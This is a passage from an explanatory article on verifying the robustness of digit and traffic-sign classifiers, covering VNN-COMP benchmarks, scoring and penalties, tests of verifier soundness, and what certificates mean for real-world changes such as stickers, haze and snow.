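The first two networks are the ones also tested on Belgian and Chinese signs. Their other parameters belong to layers that rescale values between steps. The third network has no such layers, which may partly explain its much lower accuracy, although it also receives the smallest images.

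Counting makes binarised layers fast, but replacing each value with its sign makes them harder to verify. If the input of a ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.1, its output lies between 0 and 0.1, so a small uncertainty stays small. For the same input range, the sign function can output either −1 or +1, the largest uncertainty possible. If 50 such values feed into a unit in the next layer, its sum can vary by 50 in either direction. Many attacks also work less well, because they follow the slope of the network's output, and the sign function is flat except at its jump.

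For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan picked three random images from the GTSRB test set and used five perturbation sizes, with ε equal to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. Ladner and colleagues don't give the pixel scale, but it is almost certainly 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 an ε of 1 would allow every possible image. Three networks, three images and five sizes make 45 instances, and at a limit of 480 seconds each, they total exactly the six hours allowed.

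The benchmark dates from 2023, and by 2026 it was still beyond most tools:

| Tool (2026) | Verified | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

No tool proved any instance. NeuralSAT, NNV and n2v also entered every regular benchmark, according to their developers, but none of the three appears in the results, which leave out any tool that timed out on every instance. The CORA and nnenum teams didn't list the benchmark among their entries in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

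(There is some confusion about the track. One overview by Ladner and colleagues puts the benchmark in the extended track, while another, along with the results, puts it in the regular one. The regular track is right, because the winner's total of 2,344 points only adds up if the traffic signs count.)

The 36 counterexamples aren't independent evidence, because a counterexample at an ε of 3 also works at 5, 10 and 15. One successful attack can therefore settle four of the five instances for an image. The benchmark effectively contains nine pairs of a network and an image, each with one critical ε.

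The three largest sizes account for 27 instances, so at least nine of the 36 violations must be at an ε of 1 or 3. Because any pair that fails at 1 also fails at 3, at least five of the nine pairs must fail at an ε of 3, a change of just over 1 per cent of the brightness range.

Some of these pairs may fail without any perturbation. Eraşcu and Postovan describe the images as random and don't mention checking that the network classified them correctly. If the property names the true label, a misclassified image is its own counterexample at every ε and yields five easy points. The smallest network has an accuracy of 81.54 per cent, so it has a 46 per cent chance of misclassifying at least one of three random images.

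### Picking the images

Many experiments use the first 100 test images. This is a poor choice on MNIST, because the first half of the test set contains only the field workers' digits, which the dataset's makers describe as cleaner and easier than the students' digits in the second half. On GTSRB, the first 100 test images are about as good as a random sample, because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the files. For both datasets, it is safer to draw the images at random and publish their indices.

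A random sample also largely avoids repeated images of the same sign from one track. Drawing 100 of the 12,630 GTSRB test images at random gives about 89 different signs on average, while taking the first 100 images from a folder of the training set would give four.

VNN-COMP also guards against convenient choices by having entrants fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, so nobody can tune a tool to the particular images.

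The score also depends on how misclassified images are counted. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 76 per cent of the images that the 30 × 30 traffic-sign network classifies correctly. The network's verified accuracy is then 0.76 × 0.8154, or 62 per cent, because misclassified images count as failures. Both figures are legitimate, but "76 per cent robust" can't be compared with another paper's verified accuracy unless the paper states which images it counted.

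### How far to trust the percentage

Suppose a verifier proves 76 of 100 randomly chosen images robust, and all 100 count in the total. The verified accuracy of this sample is exactly 76 per cent, but another 100 images would probably give a different figure. A standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval. For a proportion p in a sample of n, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

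where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.76 and n = 100, the limits are about 67 and 83 per cent. A rival method that proves 80 of another 100 images is well within this range, so the difference could easily be luck. Two verifiers that run on the same 100 instances are easier to compare, because both face the same easy and hard images.

Timeouts add a second uncertainty. If seven of the 24 images without a proof timed out and the other 17 are definite failures, between 76 and 83 of the 100 images are both correct and robust. A range that covers both uncertainties runs from the lower limit for 76 out of 100 to the upper limit for 83 out of 100, or about 67 to 89 per cent.

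Three images provide very little information by comparison. If all three images for one of the traffic-sign networks fail at some ε, an exact 95 per cent interval for the share of robust images runs from 0 to 71 per cent. The benchmark therefore can't measure how robust any of the three networks is, though it can show that a verifier handles binarised networks, which is presumably its purpose.

More images narrow the sampling error but not the gap that timeouts leave. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each of his networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For an ε of 2/255, the results for CNN-7 and a wider version of it were:

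| Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible share correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

CNN-7 looks clearly better on verified accuracy, with a lead of almost six points. Sampling error is only about one point either way with 10,000 images. But the wider network timed out more than twice as often, and if most of its timeouts are robust images, it could be the more robust network. The timeouts alone took about 7.6 days of computing for CNN-7 and 16.6 days for the wider network, so raising the time limit would take much more computing.

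Competition scores often don't estimate verified accuracy, because the people who propose benchmarks look for hard instances. Kaulen sorted the images for each network by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew three of every ten instances from the timeouts, although timeouts made up between 1 and 14 per cent of the full runs. The developers of α,β-CROWN went further with a benchmark of two small transformers, a more complex kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10. They removed the images that basic bounds could prove and most of those that an attack could break, then drew 100 of the rest for each network. In 2026 their verifier proved 61.5 per cent of these instances. The two networks classify only 61.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly on average, so the figure can't be their verified accuracy, which is never higher than ordinary accuracy.

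## Checking the verifier and the difficulty of the benchmark

The benchmark of two small transformers shows how hard it can be to check a verifier. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123 of the 200 instances, while ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "verified" for all 200. ACT got full marks because no tool found a counterexample to any of them. Either ACT handles transformers far better than α,β-CROWN, or some of ACT's proofs are wrong. The results that Ladner and colleagues published aren't enough to tell which.

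ACT may answer "verified" too readily. In the benchmark of slanted MNIST digits, eight of the 72 instances are violated. ACT found a counterexample for one and was penalized on the other seven, as it would be if it had wrongly reported them as verified. Faulty counterexamples are also penalized, so this isn't certain. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent from 2023, when the team behind the verifier Marabou claimed proofs for every instance of the transformer benchmark, and these later turned out to be unsound.

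The developers of α,β-CROWN filtered out most images that an attack could break from the transformer benchmark, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Exposing a false proof requires a counterexample, and the filtering removed most of the known ones.

### Planting counterexamples

SoundnessBench gets around this problem with networks that contain counterexamples known only to the people who trained them. The method has four steps:

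1. Generate random inputs with random labels. The inputs have 10, 25 or 75 values and there are two classes, so the data are much smaller than MNIST and don't show anything.
2. For half of the inputs, choose a counterexample in advance by moving every value up or down by 98 to 100 per cent of ε. This puts the counterexample close to a corner of the box.
3. Train the network to give the wrong label at the chosen point and the right label elsewhere in the box. In every round an attack searches for other inputs with the wrong label, and the network trains on what the attack found in the last 300 rounds.
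4. After 5,000 rounds, run much stronger attacks and discard every planted counterexample that they find.

The attack in step 3 is projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point and repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead, without leaving the box. Training aims for the wrong label to lead by only 0.01 at the planted point, so that the attack has little gradient to follow. Zhou and colleagues found that a much larger lead made the counterexamples easier to find. The resulting regions of wrong answers are tiny. In one network with an ε of 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input that an attack could find.

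The benchmark has 26 networks with ten planted counterexamples each. Of these 260, 206 survived the final attacks, which included 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. The benchmark also includes inputs without a planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every "verified" result is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on it and found that three gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, failed on networks with average pooling. An average pooling layer slides a window over the image and outputs the average of the values inside. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which was written as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different distance, so the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools wrongly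 verified all nine cases when they split on the activations. When they split the input range instead, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified six and NeuralSAT three. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

Researchers often check a new proof by running another verifier, but this is weak evidence if the two verifiers share code. For example, anyone who ran NeuralSAT to confirm α,β-CROWN's answers on those networks would have seen the same mistake in both.

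The 2023 version of Marabou falsely verified all ten instances with counterexamples for a network with smooth tanh activations, and 19 of 20 for two transformers. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, an external solver, but nobody has found the exact cause. The 2024 version and PyRAT gave no false proofs.

None of the verifiers gave a false proof on the plain ReLU networks, whether convolutional or fully connected, which is somewhat reassuring for tests on ordinary MNIST and GTSRB networks. But a verifier that runs out of time can't give a false proof, and timeouts were common. On the ReLU networks with one convolutional layer, the best verifier proved only 47.5 per cent of the instances without a planted counterexample.

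VNN-COMP 2026 used a newer SoundnessBench with two larger networks and 60 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, proved 14 instances, found counterexamples for 45 and got one wrong. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and PyRAT only seven, so whether a counterexample counts as hidden depends on the tool searching for it.

### Answers known in advance

SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, avoids the uncertainty of training by turning logic puzzles into ReLU networks. The method is much the same as in the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. Manino generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so he knows the right answer to all 100 instances. The puzzles have between two and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden units.

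In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 puzzles right. PyRAT made no mistakes but left 11 unsolved. NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, found all 50 solutions but couldn't prove that any of the other puzzles had no solution.

A perfect score on SAT ReLU doesn't guarantee much on other benchmarks. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties on other benchmarks in the same competition. Every SAT ReLU network is fully connected with a single hidden layer, so the benchmark can't reveal mistakes in how a verifier handles pooling or convolution.

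The images that a trained MNIST or GTSRB network misclassifies can be used to check a verifier, because each is its own counterexample if the property names the true label. A network with 98 per cent accuracy on the MNIST test set misclassifies 200 images. With its search for counterexamples switched off, the verifier should never return "verified" for any of them. This test takes little effort, but it only catches gross errors, because the counterexample is at the centre of the input box and the wrong label often scores well above the true one.

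Another check is to run the network on random inputs from the box and compare the value of every unit with the verifier's bounds. If any value falls outside its bounds by more than rounding can explain, the verifier has made an error, even if its final answer is right. ACT includes a check of this kind but still received penalties.

### When the arithmetic rounds

A verifier can also be wrong without a programming mistake. Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store rounded values. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms, which can differ between processors and software libraries. This affects MNIST networks because every first-layer unit in a fully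 connected one adds up 784 products.

The differences are normally tiny and matter only if two labels have almost the same score. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that one can look for such cases deliberately. They changed the brightness of an MNIST image until a complete verifier only just declared it robust. They then searched near the edge of the box and found an input that the network misclassified when it was actually run, so the verifier's claim was false for the network as used in practice.

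More careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't fully solve this, because it bounds the exact output of a network, while a user needs a bound on the output that a particular machine computes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) draws this distinction and presents networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable.

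A unit that computes the sum above, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, has an exact value of 1, but a machine that adds from left to right gets 0. If later layers use this value as a switch, the proof covers the network with the switch on, but the machine runs it with the switch off.

Nobody expects such a switch in an honestly trained digit classifier. In an MNIST or GTSRB test, the practical risk lies in instances very close to the critical ε, and a search for the critical ε keeps producing them. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in their 2026 description they limit the claim to ordinary processors, and PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a graphics card.

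### How the competition checks answers

VNN-COMP has to decide which counterexamples to accept despite these rounding differences. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the limits in the property file slightly. Suppose a pixel may go up to 0.5, and the property holds for all allowed values but fails at 0.50005. One tool could prove the property while another offered 0.50005 as a counterexample within the tolerance, and the rules could count both answers as correct.

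Since 2026 the input has to obey the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compare the outputs with the property:

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Points | Can it overturn another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Within the limits | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
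| Outside the limits | Any | −150 | No |

The middle row protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from that of the reference run. The new rule stops a tolerance from making the box larger. But the reference run also rounds its results, so Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still pass on one machine and fail on another.

Kaulen and colleagues report that the 150-point penalty also applied in 2025. One mistake cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing "verified" raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. This strongly deters guessing where other tools can find the counterexamples, but on a benchmark without known counterexamples, a false proof isn't penalized. A negative total on a benchmark also counts as zero, so once a tool's total is far below zero, further mistakes make no difference.

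The organisers gave 1,135 penalties in the regular track in 2026:

| Tool | Penalties | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | slanted MNIST digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | generated images (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
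| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These numbers are a poor measure of how many proofs were false, because they also include missing and invalid counterexamples. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, blames its penalties on a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. SuperSimple's penalties may come from rounding. In SAT ReLU, the only permitted inputs are isolated points where one output must not exceed zero, so a tiny error can make a valid solution look invalid.

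Penalties for wrong answers changed the ranking. NeuralSAT got 963 of the 1,080 sentence instances right, but its 86 mistakes reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 89 points there and finished third, roughly one point ahead of PyRAT. α,β-CROWN settled more SoundnessBench instances than any other tool but lost first place there because of a single error.

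### A verifier written with an AI assistant

That first place went to Vibecheck, which also came second overall, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, mostly using Opus 4.8. Code that an assistant writes quickly may contain errors that its human authors never noticed, and in a verifier such an error can produce false proofs.

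The competition penalised none of Vibecheck's answers in either track, but it checked counterexamples much more strictly than proofs. In the regular track Vibecheck reported 1,161 violations, and the organisers could confirm each by running the network. It also reported 1,947 proofs, 50 of which concern SAT ReLU puzzles known to have no solution. The rest were accepted because no other tool produced a valid counterexample, and in many cases because other verifiers also found a proof.

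The same is true of the hand-written tools, some of which have a worse record. Vibecheck's results are therefore about as trustworthy as those of its main rivals, at least on benchmarks with many counterexamples. On the transformer benchmark, where Vibecheck claimed 111 proofs, the lack of penalties is very weak evidence that its proofs are correct, and the same applies to ACT.

A better solution would be for verifiers to output each proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Some verifiers can already do this, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, that doesn't help test the many that produce no such proofs.

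### What a simple verifier can already solve

Even if every answer is right, a high score may only mean that the instances were easy. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, his minimal baseline, partly to find out which benchmarks are easy. SuperSimple uses projected gradient descent and linear bounds from auto_LiRPA, never splits a problem into cases, and ran without a graphics card.

SuperSimple correctly settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track (46 per cent). It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. The sophisticated methods therefore add mostly proofs, and counting proofs and counterexamples together makes a simple tool look closer to the best than it is.

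The benchmarks that use MNIST or GTSRB differ widely in how well they separate SuperSimple from the best tool:

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples | Best tool: proofs | Best tool: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (a third of it MNIST) | 180 | 21 | 126 | 25 | 127 |
| Slanted MNIST digits | 72 | 53 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| ReluSplitter (partly MNIST) | 120 | 28 | 24 | 96 | 24 |
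| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

On the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple, a plain program, settled 147 of the 180 instances, and all the tools together settled 153, only six more. Solving 150 instances is therefore very little evidence of a new verifier's strength. The slanted digits are a slightly better test, because the best tools can solve 11 instances that SuperSimple can't.

The traffic-sign benchmark does separate the tools, but only by how well they find counterexamples in binarised networks, because no tool has proved any of its instances. Neither this benchmark nor the CORA benchmark is therefore much of a test of how well a verifier proves properties.

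The pilot for choosing ε, which also combines an attack with an incomplete verifier, can reveal such problems before the expensive experiments.

### Making the same network harder to verify

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes existing instances harder without changing what the network computes. It looks for ReLUs whose state is already decided over the whole box and rewrites the network to make them undecided.

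A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any numbers u and t,

u = ReLU(u − t) − ReLU(t − u) + t.

If u is greater than t, the first ReLU supplies the difference and the second is zero. If u is smaller, the first is zero and the second supplies the difference. When u is the input of a ReLU and lies between 0.4 and 1.6, as in the first two-input network at the start, that ReLU is always active and the verifier has nothing to split. Replacing u by the right-hand side with t = 1 adds two ReLUs whose inputs both run from −0.6 to 0.6, so both are undecided. A verifier that uses linear formulas could represent u exactly before the replacement. If it bounds each new ReLU with a pair of parallel lines, it can now determine the value only to within 0.3 either way. The network's output is the same for every input, but a proof may now need extra splits.

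Some of the rewritten instances come from MNIST_FC, an older VNN-COMP benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers with two, four or six layers of 256 ReLUs. The rewritten instances in VNN-COMP have three times the time limit of the originals, which allows some time for the extra splits.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, a mix of original and rewritten versions. The other tools' scores were spread more evenly than on CORA, with NeuralSAT solving 108, PyRAT 94 and Bright 82. The benchmark is now too easy to rank the top two tools, but it ranks those below them well.

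Rewriting the network can also reveal a verifier's errors without a second tool. The original and rewritten networks compute the same function, so a property that holds for one must hold for the other. If the verifier proves the property for one and finds a valid counterexample for the other, its proof is wrong (rounding aside).

The added difficulty is arguably artificial. Nobody trains networks with such redundant pairs of ReLUs, and a verifier could detect these pairs and undo the splitting, which would raise its score without making it better on ordinary networks. ReluSplitter results are therefore more convincing when reported alongside results on the original networks.

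### Varying one feature at a time

A harder benchmark still doesn't show why a verifier fails. The three traffic-sign networks differ in image size, number of parameters and types of layer, so if a tool solves one and not another, any of these differences could be the cause.

*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) introduced GDVB, a benchmark generator that addresses this by varying such features systematically. GDVB starts from an existing network and property, for example an MNIST classifier and a value of ε. The user chooses which features to vary, such as the number of layers, the number of units, the input size and ε, and the program trains new networks to match.

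Testing every combination soon takes too much computation. Four features with three settings each give 81 combinations. GDVB instead picks a smaller set in which every pair of settings from different features occurs at least once. In this example, nine combinations are enough. The nine results can reveal that a verifier fails whenever large images are combined with a deep network, even if it handles large images in shallow networks and small images in deep ones. They may not reveal a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

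The method suits MNIST well, because training dozens of small digit classifiers takes little computing. It would also work for GTSRB, where the researcher has to choose an image size anyway and could add the number of classes as another feature. The networks also differ in their random starting weights, so training several for each combination of features would show whether a difference in difficulty comes from the feature or from chance.

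## What a certificate says about recognising digits and signs

If the verifier's proof is correct, the network gives the same label to every image in the box around one test image. How much we learn from this about the network's ability to read digits or signs depends on what the box contains. The box may leave out most of the changes that occur in practice, and the proved label may be wrong for some of the images in it.

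### Rounding the pixels of a digit

About four fifths of the pixels in MNIST are completely black, and many of the rest are nearly white. Rounding every value below 0.5 down to 0 and every other value up to 1 before the image enters the network can therefore undo many small changes. With an ε of 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so rounding restores both. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly the grey edges of strokes, can cross the threshold.

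A network can learn much the same trick without an explicit rounding step. A unit that computes ReLU(v − 0.3) for a pixel value v outputs zero for a black pixel, even if its value has changed by up to 0.3. Training for robustness at that ε favours such units, although they have nothing to do with the shapes of digits.

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) examined the most successful defence of the time, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on perturbed digits. They found that it did not do much better than rounding the input, and that it was easy to fool with other kinds of changes, such as large changes to a few pixels. A box with an ε of 0.3 contains images at a straight-line distance of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the original, but it excludes an image in which a single black pixel turns white, which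 is at a distance of only 1.

Networks and verifiers have improved since 2018, but MNIST hasn't changed. Most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding them removes small perturbations, and a large verified ε may still be due more to the pixels than to how well the network recognises digits. Rounding doesn't work for photographs of signs, because it would turn a photograph completely black if every value were below 0.5.

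### When the right answer changes inside the box

A certificate for a large ε can be misleading because the box may contain images that people read as another digit. With an ε of 0.1, a white stroke on black keeps a contrast of at least 0.8 with its surroundings, and a new stroke can reach only 0.1. With an ε of 0.4, the old stroke can fall to 0.6 while the background around it rises to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of 0.2. A new stroke elsewhere can reach 0.4 against black and so stand out more than the old one.

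Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this into an attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their automated method searches the training images of other digits for one that nearly matches the original after small shifts and rotations. It then moves the original towards that match as far as ε allows. They also altered some digits by hand and asked people to label the results.

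They tested these images on a network with certified training, which had a verified accuracy of 87 per cent at an ε of 0.4. On images altered within that ε, the network agreed with the human labels for 60 per cent of the images made by the automated method and 12 per cent of those made by hand. The second figure is about what random guessing among ten digits would give.

The verifier worked correctly, but these images show that the property it checked was wrong at this ε. If a box around a 7 contains an image that people read as a 3, a proof that the network classifies every image in the box as a 7 also proves that it misclassifies that one. Tramèr and colleagues built their images to cause this failure, so the 12 per cent figure does not estimate the network's accuracy on ordinary handwriting.

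A larger verified ε isn't always better. Once the box contains images with a different true label, a network can pass the test only by misreading those images. Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse on images of this kind. Anyone who wants to report a large ε should first show people some altered images from the box. Images moved towards the nearest other class are a much better test than random noise, which rarely makes one digit look like another.

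### What happens to a sign on the road

The box for local robustness lets every pixel change independently, but only slightly. Changes on a road tend to be large and coordinated. A shadow darkens thousands of pixels together, and a different viewing angle moves the edges of the sign to other pixels. Shifting a 32-pixel crop sideways by one pixel can change a value on the border between red and white by most of the brightness range. A certificate for an ε of 0.01 therefore covers almost no shifted images.

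Stickers change a small part of the sign by a large amount. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed black and white stickers designed to fool a network from many distances and angles, and put them on a real American stop sign. The network classified the sign as the chosen speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the frames taken from a moving car. The stickers are a more serious threat than a per-pixel counterexample because they stayed effective over most of the car's approach. A per-pixel counterexample applies to one photograph, and the network may well classify the next frame correctly.

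A verifier can describe a sticker as a box in which a few pixels take any value and all the others stay fixed. Nobody knows in advance where the sticker will be, so each possible position needs its own proof. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels fits at 784 positions in a 32 × 32 image. At 30 seconds per proof, one photograph would take six and a half hours, and the stop sign had several stickers. Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) presents one that replaces the exact problem with an easier one. The true label can also become a problem again, since a patch that hides the "5" on a 50 limit sign leaves no right answer to prove.

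Some changes in light and weather are easier to handle than stickers. Haze, for instance, roughly mixes every pixel with the same pale grey. If x is the original image, c the grey and t the amount of haze, the hazy image is (1 − t)x + tc. Only t varies, so a verifier can add this formula in front of the network as a linear layer and search one dimension instead of 3,072. At t = 0.3, a black pixel under a grey of 0.8 rises by 0.24, far more than any practical ε on GTSRB. But the hazy images form only a line, so a proof for them may be much easier than one for a small box.

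*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines testing and formal verification for haze, blur and contrast changes on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The recent GTSRB results described so far all concern per-pixel changes. There seem to be no proofs about rain or dirt on German signs, probably because neither has a simple formula.

The nearest recent result on changes of viewpoint comes from indoor scenes. Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a benchmark in which a camera moves forwards or backwards or turns slightly in front of one of 20 kinds of object. MetaRoom uses a dense three-dimensional scan to work out what the camera would see from each position, and records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. These limits define the box of images that the verifier checks. In 2026 the best tools proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six.

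The camera movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second, and about 56 centimetres between two frames of the camera that recorded GTSRB. The box also lets the pixels vary independently, so it includes many pictures that no camera position would produce. This doesn't weaken the proofs, but some of the six counterexamples may be such pictures.

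All of these tests assume that another system has already found the sign and cropped the photograph to it, so a certificate for a GTSRB classifier doesn't cover that step. The competition has a separate benchmark for object detection, which uses a reduced version of the detector YOLO and images of 52 × 52 pixels. Its property holds if at least one predicted box still has the right label with enough confidence.

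### A learned generator in front of the classifier

Snow on a sign is hard to write as a formula, but people can collect photographs of it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the formula with a network that has learned the change from examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generator on original images and changed versions of them. It takes an image and a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and produces a changed image. Different codes give different amounts or forms of the change.
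2. Connect the generator's output to the classifier's input, so that the two form a single network.
3. Fix the original image, let the code vary within a distance δ of a centre computed for that image, and ask a verifier to prove that the classifier's label is correct throughout.

Generators often end in sigmoids to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, but a verifier can't split these curves into linear cases. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines. If the verifier then finds a counterexample that depends on a point off the curve, they add a bent line that excludes the point and run the verifier again. For one pair of MNIST networks, this raised the largest provable δ from an average of 0.139 to 0.157.

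They then trained a generator for each of several changes and tested 100 images per change, with a limit of 20 minutes each. The table gives the number of images with a proof:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
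| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For shear, which slants a digit as italic type does, the number of proofs falls from 76 to four when δ doubles, but some of the missing proofs may be timeouts. δ measures distance in the code, not degrees of slant. The generator rescales this distance for each image, and every generator has its own code, so the rows of the table don't show whether a network copes better with blur than with rotation. The images are also the first 100 that the network classified correctly, which on MNIST come from the easier half of the test set.

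Proofs can still reveal differences that an accuracy test misses. Two networks correctly classified 78.7 and 79.5 per cent of slanted digits from the generator. At a δ of 0.1, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues certified 37.0 per cent of the images they tried for the first network and 73.8 per cent for the second. Timeouts could also explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

A proof covers only the images that the generator produces, which is the main weakness of this approach. In an extreme case, a generator might ignore its code and always return the same clean digit. Every proof would then succeed without covering slanted handwriting. A generator that produces unreadable images is easier to notice, because a person can look at the counterexample and see that the classifier didn't cause the failure. A successful proof provides no image to inspect, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues want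 people to check what the generators have learned as well as the counterexamples.

A mathematical result supports the generator. If training goes well enough, then for any given real example of the change, there is with high probability some code within a limited distance that produces an image close to it. The real image may still fall just outside the proved set. A small per-pixel box around every generated image would cover it if the necessary size were known. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for the result may not hold in practice.

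The competition's benchmark of slanted MNIST digits works the same way. The combined network has 792 inputs, presumably 784 for the fixed image and eight for the code, so only about eight can vary. That helps explain why the best tools settled every instance within the five-minute limit for each. Sigmoids at the end of a small generator evidently no longer cause these tools much trouble. The results don't show that MNIST networks now handle slanted writing, since Ladner and colleagues don't give the sizes of δ and every instance uses the same generator.

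For traffic signs, the method remains mostly a proposal. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues illustrate it with a street sign under different amounts of snow, but their experiments are on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A generator for road conditions would need many photographs of the same signs in different weather and light. GTSRB can't supply them, because each of its signs appears in only one track. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues note that collecting them would be expensive, but think the cost may be justified where safety depends on it.

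### Keeping to likely inputs

Generators can also help with properties that don't start from a particular image. Suppose a digit classifier should be confident whenever it labels an image 7. A verifier that can choose any input will usually return a meaningless pattern of grey dots that the network labels 7 with low confidence. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) restricts the search to images that resemble the training data.

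They use a flow model, a network that can run in both directions. In one direction it turns a list of random numbers into an image, and in the other it recovers the numbers from the image. A typical layer splits the list into parts a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with b + m(a), where m is a small ReLU network. Subtracting m(a) reverses the step. These layers preserve volume, so the most likely lists of numbers become the most likely images. The most likely images therefore correspond to a simple region around zero, which a verifier can describe with linear constraints.

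Abu Zaid and colleagues trained one flow model per digit on MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Without the flow model, the counterexamples to the confidence property were noise. When they used it to restrict the search to the most typical 1 per cent of images, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8, which makes them more useful for improving the classifier.

The "most typical 1 per cent" of lists of random numbers can include very unusual ones. If each of 100 random numbers has an average size of 1, their sizes add up to about 100. The most typical 1 per cent of lists are those whose sizes add up to less than about 78. These include a list in which one number is nearly 78 and the rest are zero, although the largest of 100 such numbers is normally only about 5. Solvers tend to return extreme points like this, and Abu Zaid and colleagues found that the resulting images often didn't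 look like real digits. Using a different distribution for the random numbers reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

A proof for this region would also leave out 99 per cent of real digits, assuming that the flow model is accurate. Enlarging the region makes the proof harder. In one experiment, the verifier Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN, which computes bounds without an exact search, verified in 20 milliseconds. Unusual inputs may matter most in traffic, where a driver would still expect the car to stop at a stop sign half covered in snow.

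### The case for small per-pixel changes

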